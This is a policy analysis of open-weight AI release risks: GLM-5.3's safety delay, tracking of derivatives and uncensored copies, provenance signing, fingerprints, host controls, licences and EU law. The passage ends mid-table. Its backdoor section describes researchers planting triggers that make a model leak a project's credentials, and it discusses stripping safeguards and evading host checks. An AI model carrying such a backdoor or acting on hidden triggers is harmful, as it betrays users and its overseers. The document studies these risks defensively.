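The most important thing the delay could have done was give Z.ai a chance to change its mind. A developer uses that chance only if it has decided which results would stop the release. Before the partners had finished, Z.ai announced roughly when it would publish, and it published on the fourteenth day. It may have been willing to wait longer, but it gave no public sign of what would have persuaded it to.

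#### What Z.ai disclosed

Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 reports scores on hacking tests and describes how the company ran them, in more detail than many developers provide. It gives no information from the two-week safety review, such as who the partners were, what they tested, whether they found anything, or what Z.ai changed as a result. The card also has no results for a version with its refusals removed or with further training in hacking.

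OpenAI had set a higher standard a year earlier. It delayed gpt-oss in July 2025, citing safety, and when it released the weights, it also published its tests of versions it had deliberately made harmful. Those tests had weaknesses, but outsiders could examine and criticise them.

Outside evidence on GLM-5.3 came too late to affect the decision to publish its weights. CAISI published its assessment on September 17, 20 days after the weights were released, and found the model to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic's study followed on September 29. By then, many people had downloaded the model. An early count on Hugging Face showed more than 410,000 downloads in a month, although that number can include repeated and automatic downloads.

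Concordia AI and Z.ai use GLM-5.3 in their framework as an example of choosing a suitable release channel. But by the framework's own definition, full publication requires the risk from modified versions to be broadly acceptable, and Z.ai has published no evidence of that for GLM-5.3. Z.ai broke no promise, because the definition didn't exist in August. Its decision might have been right, given how useful the model could be to defenders. However, nobody outside the company can check the reasoning, and a regulator shouldn't accept a similar delay as proof of safety.

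### Waiting until an ability is old

A developer could avoid some of these judgments by publishing weights only after comparable abilities had been available elsewhere for a set time, for example twelve months after the release of the first closed model with the same ability. Defenders would then always have the same minimum period to prepare.

Much would depend on how "the same ability" is defined. For example, CAISI and AISI matched GLM-5.2 to three different closed models, depending on the test.

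| Comparison | Closed model matched | Closed model released | Earliest date under a 12-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | November 2026 |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | December 11, 2026 |
| AISI and CAISI, other hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | February 5, 2027 |

Z.ai actually published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. A cautious rule would use the latest date in the table, because an average can hide the one ability that makes a model dangerous.

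The length of the wait matters just as much. Under a six-month rule, GLM-5.2 would have passed on overall ability, but its hacking ability would have delayed its release by about seven weeks, to August 5. Given AISI's figure of four to seven months for the lag in hacking ability, a three-month rule would rarely delay a leading model on those tests, while a twelve-month rule would delay nearly every leading model.

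It's also unclear when the waiting period should begin. If it began when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, they could prepare while everyone else waited for their fixes. More defenders would have the full period if it began when the first comparable closed model went on general sale. This is fairer, but it would let a closed developer delay its rivals' releases by keeping its own best model private.

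Concordia AI and Z.ai suggest something similar to a lag rule, in which the amount of scrutiny depends on how a model's capabilities compare with those of the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that equals them would need standard tests, and one well below them would need only lighter checks. This saves effort on weak models, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon could qualify for lighter checks because closed models have improved, even though it is no less dangerous.

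A capability's age is a reasonable guide to its risk only where defenders can use the time to prepare, which is far easier in software than in biology. A lag rule would therefore work best as a minimum wait before release for hacking abilities, alongside an absolute threshold for biological abilities.

### Releases on a schedule

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, proposes a legal incentive for companies to publish open weights regularly. American AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models. The institute would grant this protection only to companies that promised to publish capable open-weight models at predictable intervals, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

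The institute is mainly concerned that American open-weight releases are voluntary and irregular, so other companies can't plan around them. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of the Chinese models used one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American ones. Regular releases would give developers more choice, and competition between companies hosting the models would keep prices low.

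Compulsory independent testing would be a clear improvement on the GLM-5.3 process. The scheme might also make it easier for leading developers to hold back a dangerous model together, because it would protect cooperation on safety. Competitors that agree to delay a product can otherwise face antitrust trouble. The scheme wouldn't bind Chinese companies or any American company that declined the offer.

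The institute accepts that only a narrow range of models would be suitable. They would have to be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and not so advanced that rivals could copy valuable secrets from them. This range was very narrow in August 2026. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of useful work, while the leading closed models listed in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* scored between 61 and 63. An American company could have beaten GLM-5.3 on that index only by releasing a model close to its best.

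Better security could still attract users to American open-weight models and make them worth having, even if they were slightly less capable than the best Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute cites CAISI's 2025 tests, in which common jailbreaks got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. That difference would do little to stop a determined attacker who has the weights. But OpenAI's gpt-oss also resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the tests, and that protection is more likely to last after release.

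The schedule would be the riskiest part, because a company that had promised customers a new model every six months would lose money and trust whenever an evaluator failed one. It would then have a strong incentive to choose lenient evaluators or argue about the threshold. To prevent this, an independent body should choose the evaluator and set the threshold before seeing the results, and a company whose model failed should keep its antitrust protection if it withheld the weights.

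## Tracking copies and modified versions

Once a model's weights are public, outsiders can count downloads, read the descriptions people attach to modified versions, and compare files. These methods work fairly well on copies that people share openly but reveal almost nothing about copies on private machines.

| What someone does with the model | What an outsider can observe | What the outsider can't observe |
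|---|---|---|
| Downloads it | A higher download count | Who it was, and how many more copies they make |
| Compresses it | A new upload, usually naming the original | Any damage to its safeguards, until somebody tests it |
| Fine-tunes it | A new upload and its description | The training data, unless the uploader shares it |
| Merges it with another model | A new upload, sometimes naming both parents | How much of its behaviour comes from each parent |
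| Uploads it under another name | A model with no declared parent | The link to the original, without a technical comparison |
| Uses it privately | Nothing, unless the results turn up elsewhere | Almost everything |

### Downloads and family trees

Hugging Face lets anyone automatically retrieve a model's download count, creation date and tags, as *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) used such data to follow about 1,500 leading open-weight language models from November 2023 to March 2026. They report over 3 billion downloads in total, but 2.04 billion in a breakdown by American, Chinese and European developers, which is six times the figure for a year earlier. They removed suspicious spikes from the older data, which may explain part of the difference between the two totals.

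In these figures, a download is any request for a model's files, including automated requests. A test system that fetches a small model every night adds about 30 downloads a month, while a company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand servers adds one. The figures also leave out downloads from other platforms, such as China's ModelScope. Lambert and Brand think the broad trends are sound because other measures of use show similar patterns.

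Models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which worry evaluators least, account for about three quarters of all downloads. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the 2.04 billion downloads, or 46%. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as OpenAI, Nvidia, Moonshot and three other developers combined. A dangerous frontier model could therefore reach every group able to run it and still not stand out in the download totals.

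People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can tag it with the name of its parent model, and researchers use these tags to draw family trees of models. By February 2026, 69% of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted came from Qwen models. They left out derivatives with five downloads or fewer and versions only repackaged to run on people's own computers, so their counts are far from complete.

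A model's family tree can be several generations deep. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. Each round adds a chance that the uploader will name the parent model incorrectly or not at all. If every uploader had a 90% chance of naming the parent correctly, a chain of three modifications would have a complete record only 73% of the time.

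### Versions without safeguards

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, gives the most recent count of models whose makers had deliberately removed their safety training. The company searched Hugging Face for uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026 and had GPT-5 sort 17,727 candidates. It found 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies, or 2.4 for each original. It also found 547 merged models and 178 datasets for removing safeguards.

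At least 1,055 accounts had published originals of these models, and 61% of those accounts had published only one. Copying was more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. Because the copies are in separate accounts, they stay available even if the platform removes the original. Producers published about 89 originals a month until new software made the job easier in November 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

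These numbers are approximate. Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions by hand, and the researchers counted uploads, so one set of weights can appear several times. They also didn't search ModelScope or private collections.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), gives a higher figure of 11,598 models without safeguards among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. But the most downloaded model on that list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that nobody had modified to remove safeguards. Its 20 million downloads are about 11% of the list's total.

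Both studies found thousands of models without safeguards, but the count is a poor measure of the danger. The largest group in 10a Labs' data, 41% of the uploads, consists of models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which run on a laptop and are far weaker than frontier models. One altered copy of a model like Kimi K3 could pose more danger than all of them combined. A monitoring body should therefore record how capable each altered model is, as well as how many there are.

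### Checking where a file came from

Modified copies can also endanger the people who download them. On October 16, 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia for companies that run open-weight models. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means checking that a file is the one its developer published before testing how it behaves.

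The order matters because a model can pass every test and still contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery put one in a small Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers used the altered model as a coding assistant, the trigger caused it to hand over a project's credentials. In a separate study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. These demonstrations don't show how common such backdoors are in practice.

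If a trigger appears by chance in one of every million test prompts, a company that tries 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of finding it. The company would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance, and an attacker could choose a rarer trigger.

Cryptographic signing avoids this search. The developer runs the model's files through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The developer then signs the code with a secret key. A user recalculates the code from their copy and checks the signature against it with the developer's public key. If the signature matches, the files are exactly the ones the developer signed. Nvidia signs models in its catalogue this way. The guidance tells companies to record a missing signature as an open risk.

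A signature doesn't show that a model is safe, since the signer could have planted a backdoor. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) leaves users to decide which signers to trust. It also proposes signed records of each change to a model, so that a derivative could carry its own history. These records could help companies track even their own changes. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), companies rarely record how they alter models after downloading them.

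Such a history would need to cover the whole chain, because backdoors have survived later fine-tuning or passed from one model to another through distillation in experiments cited by Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) in *Models don't have passports*. Signing helps honest users avoid altered files, but it won't help anyone find malicious copies, because people who strip a model's safeguards have no reason to sign the result or record what they did.

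### Inferring a model's parents

Investigators can look for the parent of an unlabelled model by comparing fingerprints, which are measurements that tend to be similar in related models. Some fingerprints come from the weights, so investigators need the file. Others come from the model's outputs, and a few of these work on a model available only through a service.

Chang and colleagues, from Cisco and the company VAIL, tested both kinds on Nvidia's Nemotron models. Nvidia built some of these from Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights and some from its own. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a large catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models.

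| Documented origin of the Nemotron model | Qwen share of the 15 closest models, by weights | Qwen share of the 100 closest models, by outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The averages match the documented family history, but individual results can be badly wrong. When models are compared by their outputs, at least one model built from Qwen weights had no Qwen models among its 100 closest matches, while one built from Nvidia's own weights had 38 Qwen models among its closest 100. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain some of the resemblance. Chang and colleagues therefore treat similarity as a reason to investigate, not as proof that one model was built from another.

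Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, show how shared data can mislead. They gave 32 models 250 fixed prompts and compared the words each model ranked as most likely. Their score is the Jaccard overlap:

J = words on both lists ÷ different words on either list

If two lists of ten words have eight in common, J is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. Models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48 on average, while models fine-tuned from the same base scored 0.39. Shared training data can therefore produce a closer match than a shared base model. A copy changed only by compressing each weight to 4 bits scored between 0.82 and 0.85 against its original. The closest pair of different models scored 0.81, just 0.01 below the bottom of that range.

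Developers can also plant a fingerprint before release, for example by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. Planted fingerprints give stronger evidence of descent, since an unrelated model is unlikely to give that answer, but they can wear off. *ForgetMark* (2026) found that its own fingerprint faded with continued fine-tuning, and that an older fingerprint degraded quickly when the model was merged with another.

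Newer methods have better reported results. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a fingerprint that was detected in all 57 tests and could pass to a student model through distillation, where five earlier methods failed. But the method was checked for false alarms on only three models without the fingerprint. A method that was wrong about half of all such models would still have a one in eight chance of passing that check. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) claims that its fingerprint survives fine-tuning, merging, compression and deliberate attempts to defeat it. These results come from the inventors' own tests, and such tests often proved too optimistic for built-in safeguards.

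*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for recognising copies of a model by how they refuse requests. It works after fine-tuning, merging and compression, but is vulnerable when someone removes the model's safety training. Copies without safety training matter most, and they may also be the hardest to recognise.

Fingerprints are much better for examining one suspicious model than for searching a whole platform. Suppose 100 of a million uploads are disguised copies of a dangerous model, and a tool catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Investigators would get 90 correct matches and about 10,000 false ones.

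### Watermarks

*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes watermarks, which help identify the model that wrote a text, from fingerprints, which help identify a model's parent. In one common watermark design, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, then nudges the model towards one half. Without the watermark, a 200-word text would contain about 100 words from the favoured halves. A count of 140 would be more than five standard deviations higher, which is strong evidence of the watermark.

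Watermarking works for a closed service because the developer controls the software that picks each word. Someone running an open-weight model can leave the watermarking step out. Developers can try to train a watermark into the weights, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that fine-tuning and other changes to the weights can remove it. Watermarks can still help researchers study how AI-generated text spreads, because many people won't bother to remove them, but no one can tell from a missing watermark who or what wrote a text.

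### Looking for misuse

Outsiders can't watch private use, so they look for its effects. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests studying abuse of comparable closed services, on the assumption that people attempt similar things with downloaded models. This is reasonable for common crimes, but it could miss the most careful attackers, who have good reason to avoid any service that can monitor what they type.

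10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended models without safeguards. It classified 411 of them as openly malicious, including tools for fraud and malware. The other 1,232 could have had legitimate or harmful uses. The applications had an average of seven "stars", GitHub's equivalent of likes, so most had probably attracted little attention. They are evidence of what some people want to do with these models, but they don't show whether any attacks succeeded.

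New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began months before the surge in new models without safeguards, and 10a Labs links it to software that made existing models easier to install. This suggests that monitors should watch closely for when a capable model becomes easy to run, which can be some time after its release.

Threat-intelligence companies read criminal forums and investigate attacks. Axios reported in June 2026 that criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots from each other could now build their own with GLM-5.2. If they do, investigators will have fewer sellers to watch. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-written malware found in real attacks was still poor, and that attackers' skills hadn't caught up with their ambitions. Forums are also a biased source, because boastful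 beginners post more than skilled attackers who want to stay hidden.

Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI. They help track a particular model only when somebody can connect it to the harm, and malicious code isn't normally labeled with the name of the model that generated it. Investigators who seize an attacker's computer have a better chance of identifying the model, because they can compare any weights stored there with published ones.

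Governments could also test popular derivatives regularly. The official assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 covered only the developers' own versions. Testers wouldn't need to examine thousands of models, because ten accounts had published 45% of the models in 10a Labs' data and a single family powered 30% of the applications. Testing the 20 most used derivatives every three months would cover a good part of public use.

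The tools for this are improving. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that in December 2026 Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tests and other tools developed with Microsoft and others. Such tests can quickly compare many versions of a model, but a government would still need worst-case evaluations for the most capable ones.

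### One month after a major release

The case of GLM-5.3 shows what a monitoring body could realistically learn in a month. The body would have had Hugging Face's download count and CAISI's assessment of the model's hacking ability. It could also have listed the models labeled as derivatives of GLM-5.3, tested the most popular ones, and collected forum posts about GLM-5.3.

It couldn't have shown how many users the download count represented, or how many of them had bad intentions. It would have missed every private fine-tune and most disguised copies. Even some basic facts about the original model were still missing when the month ended, because Anthropic's study of how easily people could get past the model's refusals came out a day later.

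Finding no misuse in the first month would also be weak evidence that nobody was misusing the model. Suppose attackers used it in ten attacks, and investigators had a 5% chance of identifying the model in each one. They would have a 60% chance of missing it in all ten. Many attackers would also need longer than a month to set up and use a model of that size. A monitoring body should therefore report how likely it was to notice misuse, as well as how much it found.

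### What more information would cost

The surest way to learn more would be to add software to the models that reports how people use them. This would take away the privacy that leads many organisations to choose open weights. It also wouldn't work against attackers, who could remove the software or disconnect the computer, so nearly all the burden would fall on honest users.

Recording the names of people who download a model would reveal less about them but would also be less useful, because one registered person could pass the weights to any number of others. A list of people who downloaded versions without safeguards would also include security staff who had legitimate requests refused by other models.

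Even research based on public information can cast suspicion on the wrong people. 10a Labs published the usernames of the accounts that shared the most compressed copies. One of the top three accounts belongs to a student. It holds more than 26,000 converted models, and only a small, incidental share of them lack safeguards. Public reports could give totals instead of usernames, with account details available only to investigators with a specific reason to see them.

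Monitoring bodies can learn much more before they need to watch private users. They could fund regular tests of popular derivatives and ask platforms for download counts that separate automated from human downloads. Investigators who find a model on an attacker's computer could send its hash and fingerprint to a shared register, without including anything about the victim.

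## Control through hosts, model platforms and hardware

Outsiders can see little of what people do with a model on private machines, but few people own a machine that can run the largest models. Most users of a model like Kimi K3 rent access from a hosting provider, which can screen them and refuse service much as the developer of a closed model can. How long this control lasts depends on how soon models with the same abilities can run on cheaper hardware.

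### How much memory a model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if all its weights fit in fast memory. The space they take up is

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

SemiAnalysis lists Kimi K3 as having 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format, which is 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the files on Hugging Face take up 1.56 terabytes. They are probably larger because the format also stores scaling factors and some parts of the model use more bits. A server with eight 141-gigabyte graphics chips holds 1.13 terabytes, so K3 needs two such servers. A single server with eight newer 288-gigabyte chips could hold it.

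K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many sections and uses only a few of them for each token. Nvidia, which offers K3 on its own servers, says the model uses 104 billion weights at a time, while The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* gives about 50 billion. This design saves a lot of calculation but doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different sections.

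Renting the hardware is much easier than buying it. If each chip cost $3 an hour, sixteen of them would cost about $1,150 a day, which an organised criminal group could afford. Someone who rents bare servers and installs K3 on them also avoids the model hosts. The company that owns the servers knows who is paying but doesn't normally see what the customer asks the model.

### What hosts can do

A hosting provider can verify customers' identities, run classifiers on their requests and the model's answers, keep logs, and suspend accounts. Logs are especially useful for detecting attacks spread over many requests, each of which may look harmless on its own. But some customers choose a host because it promises not to store their requests. Hosts that let customers fine-tune a model must also assume that it may no longer refuse harmful requests, which leaves only the host's own classifiers to block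 them.

Help Net Security reported that Microsoft and Nvidia recommend similar controls in their joint guidance. A company can update a filter faster than a developer can retrain a model and distribute the new weights.

Hosts can also change their rules at any time. Under Z.ai's *Terms of Use*, a customer who objects to a change must close their account and stop using the service. By contrast, a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 keeps the permissive MIT licence it came with, whatever Z.ai decides later.

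There is little public evidence of how carefully hosts check their customers. Featherless, Vultr and Doubleword all sell access to GLM-5.3, and Doubleword lists cybersecurity analysis among the model's uses. Security testing is legitimate, but a hired tester and a criminal may send nearly identical requests, so a host that wants to serve testers needs to know who its customers are. Hosts may run checks they don't advertise, since describing a filter in detail helps people get around it.

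A strict host can refuse a customer, but the customer can go to another host. Willison reported that on the day Moonshot released K3's weights, seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Switching usually means changing a web address and an access key. If each of the seven independently had a 90% chance of turning away a particular malicious customer, there would be only a 48% chance that all seven did so. A patient attacker could also divide a job among several hosts so that no host's logs contain the whole job.

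Hosts could share information about the customers they ban. That would make switching hosts harder, but Anthropic's experience with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts suggests that determined users would return under other names. They could also move to a host in a country that doesn't take part. Such a host wouldn't need American chips, because Z.ai's instructions for running GLM-5.3 cover Huawei's Ascend processors, as noze points out.

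### The GLM-5.3 licence

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence but wrote a new licence for GLM-5.3. According to noze, the new licence follows the MIT text almost word for word and adds one condition, which *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes in full. A company must pass Z.ai's security review before it uses GLM-5.3 or a derivative for any commercial purpose if it runs a "Model as a Service" business and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $10 billion over twelve consecutive months.

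A company runs a Model as a Service business if it gives others access to a model and meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. The licence exempts companies that build the model into a specific feature of a product and those that only pass requests to another host. OpenRouter's routing service therefore seems to be exempt.

The revenue threshold covers the largest cloud companies but not small hosts. This is a strange choice for a safety measure, because the largest companies already have big security teams, and a malicious customer has more reason to look for a small host with few checks. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has no such condition.

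The clause doesn't specify what a host must do to pass the review. Z.ai decides the scope and method, provided it does so "reasonably", and could ask for customer checks and classifiers or something much narrower. Z.ai also sells access to GLM-5.3, so it would be reviewing its competitors. The clause doesn't provide for further inspection once a host has passed.

Normally only Z.ai could enforce the licence, because governments and victims of an attack aren't parties to it. Z.ai would easily notice if a large cloud company sold GLM-5.3 without a review, but it might have to sue in the host's own country. The court would then have to decide which companies count as affiliates. Brand and Lambert note that the English text doesn't define "affiliate", while the Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law defines. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, which an automatic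 process produces. If it doesn't, Z.ai would have to show that the host had agreed to a contract.

A large company would probably either comply with the licence or leave GLM-5.3 out of its catalogue, since one model is rarely worth a public legal dispute. The licence does not stop a criminal who downloads the weights for private use.

Moonshot's requirement for a separate agreement covers many more hosts than Z.ai's, because its threshold is 500 times lower, at $20 million. The clause appears to be commercial, but Moonshot could also use the agreements to require hosts to check their customers. MiniMax's licence for its M3 model combines a revenue threshold with a list of prohibited uses.

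Z.ai also promised a "trusted access" programme when it announced GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported that only verified users would get the model's most sensitive hacking functions. This can work on Z.ai's own service, where the company can link every request to an account. It can also spare legitimate security teams refusals like those Hugging Face met in July. But now that the weights are public, anyone running GLM-5.3 elsewhere can try to use the same functions without verification.

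### What model platforms can remove

Platforms such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, disable downloads, or gate the model by requiring users to log in, accept conditions and sometimes wait for approval. A demonstration page on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, uses gating to recreate Z.ai's application form for security partners, and a person reviews each request.

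Gating failed in the best-known early case. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted the weights publicly, and they spread through file-sharing networks.

Removal has the same weakness. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers withdrew WizardLM-2 about a day after releasing it because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights and uploaded their own copies. Copies can also be on the same platform as the original. One Hugging Face account has duplicated Z.ai's earlier *GLM-5* under the name X-5, as the MIT licence allows. The account still names the original on that page, but someone disguising a copy would leave the name out.

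Even large models can be copied quickly. K3 takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. By September 2, about a week after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, noze counted 94,403 downloads of the model and another 74,544 of one set of compressed versions. Even if those counts include many repeats, removing the original page then would have been far too late to stop copies from spreading.

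Governments can also put pressure on app stores. South Korea had DeepSeek's chatbot temporarily removed from the country's stores over allegations that it sent users' data to China, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. The removal kept new users away from DeepSeek's own service, the source of the privacy concern, but didn't affect copies of the weights.

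#### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The platform hosts over three million models and has 18 million users, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting open-weight models from every developer and wouldn't require Nvidia's chips. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

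The main safety question is whether Nvidia would remove a dangerous model. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep open-weight models available because it sells the chips that people use to run them, and it signed the July letter defending them. But it also has a reputation and government relations to protect, and it has more money than Hugging Face to spend on checking uploads.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could also bring Hugging Face under the GLM-5.3 licence's review. Clubic's *NVIDIA peut-il confisquer l’IA* puts Hugging Face's yearly revenue at about $150 million, far below the licence's threshold, but the licence counts affiliates' revenue too. Z.ai could then insist on reviewing Hugging Face if it sold access to GLM-5.3 on its own servers.

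### Large models on smaller machines

Compression reduces the number of bits used to store each weight in a model. Unsloth, which prepares models to run on people's own computers, offers GLM-5.3 in several sizes on its page *GLM 5.3 GGUF*. KIberblick listed the sizes at the end of August. The averages in the table are each file's size divided by the model's 753 billion weights.

| File size | Average bits per weight | Smallest suitable machine |
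|---|---|---|
| 1,508 GB (uncompressed) | 16 | Two servers with eight 141 GB chips each |
| 801 GB | 8.5 | One such server |
| 467 GB | 5.0 | A desktop with 512 GB of memory |
| 254 GB | 2.7 | A desktop with 256 GB, with very little room to spare |
| 217 GB | 2.3 | A desktop with 256 GB |

A Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes costs a little over €10,000. KIberblick warns of clear losses in quality for the smallest version, and nobody appears to have published a test of how much hacking ability it keeps. Desktops are also slow. Z.ai assumed in its tests that GLM-5.3 produces 115 tokens a second. If a desktop produced 20, it would take about 14 hours to generate a million tokens instead of two and a half.

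KIberblick argues that the release helps attackers less than it seems to, because anyone who can afford such a machine could already have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. This is true of the cost, but an attacker who runs the model on their own machine has no host that can close their account.

A single gaming graphics card is a better measure of what ordinary people can run. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the lag in practical use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular benchmarks. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on open-weight models showed no newer estimate for consumer hardware.

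In *The Desktop Frontier*, a conference talk about running AI locally, Osman (2026) suggested a longer wait, expecting a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to fit on one 32-gigabyte gaming card in roughly 18 months. At 4 bits per weight, such a card holds at most 64 billion weights, about a twelfth of GLM-5.2's total. Two successive improvements of the size Z.ai claims for GLM-5.4 (three- to fourfold) would be enough, but neither Z.ai's claim nor Osman's forecast has independent support.

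### How long control through hosts lasts

A model's size is a poor guide to how long its abilities will require large servers. A month after Moonshot released K3's weights, Z.ai released GLM-5.3's, which did much better on ExploitBench with about a quarter as many parameters, according to its model card. Anyone relying on K3's size to limit access to its hacking ability would have delayed that access by only about a month.

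The period of control also differs greatly between users.

| User | How long hosts can control use of a model like GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| A company that rents access | As long as it keeps renting |
| A government or criminal group with its own or rented servers | Not at all once the weights are public |
| A skilled person with a large desktop | A few days, until compressed versions appear |
| A skilled person with one gaming card | From a few months to about a year and a half |
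| Someone who can't install a model | Until somebody offers an unfiltered service or an easy installer |

The range for gaming cards combines two estimates with different starting points. Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months is measured from the release of the closed model. Epoch AI also found that large open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, which leaves two to eight months between the large open-weight model and one that fits on a gaming card. Osman's estimate for that same gap is 18 months. The longer figure is probably more accurate for hacking, because Epoch's 2025 comparison relied mainly on tests with short questions, while an attack on a company network can require millions of tokens.

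Companies that rent access to models from hosts are the easiest users to control and mostly the least dangerous. Straight Arrow News reported that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed that they run Chinese open-weight models. Such companies want a supplier that follows the law. Checks by hosts can still catch a dishonest employee or a stolen account.

Hosts' checks could prevent more harm from novices than from any other group, because novices can't install a large model or remove its safeguards themselves. But they lose nothing by waiting for someone more skilled to do both. Once a criminal group runs GLM-5.3 on rented servers and sells unfiltered access, a novice only needs to buy a subscription. Server companies and payment processors may then be better placed than model hosts to shut the service down.

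## What the law covers and where it stops

Hosts and developers mostly decide for themselves how carefully to check their customers and models. The European Union imposes binding duties on some developers of open-weight models. The United States relies mainly on voluntary testing. China, where most of the leading open-weight developers are based, began registering some releases in October 2026. None of the three requires an independent worst-case evaluation before a developer publishes weights.

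### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new one on the EU market has had four basic duties under Article 53. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two.

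The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which mainly means its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though this protection does little once anyone can download the weights.

Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because many businesses use it.

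The exemption also depends on the licence. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a licence doesn't count as open source if it limits use by the number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's for GLM-5.3 put extra conditions on large companies, so both models would probably lose the exemption regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. GLM-5.2, which is under the MIT licence, would keep the exemption unless the model posed systemic risk.

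### Which models cross the threshold

Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore roughly

training operations = 6 × active weights × training tokens

For a mixture-of-experts model, only the weights used for each token count toward training compute. Z.ai reports that GLM-5, an earlier model in the same family as GLM-5.3, has 40 billion active weights and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. These figures give 6.8 × 10^24 operations. Meta and DeepSeek have published the corresponding figures for the older models in the table. The last row assumes that someone fine-tunes GLM-5 on a billion tokens.

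| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times |
| DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
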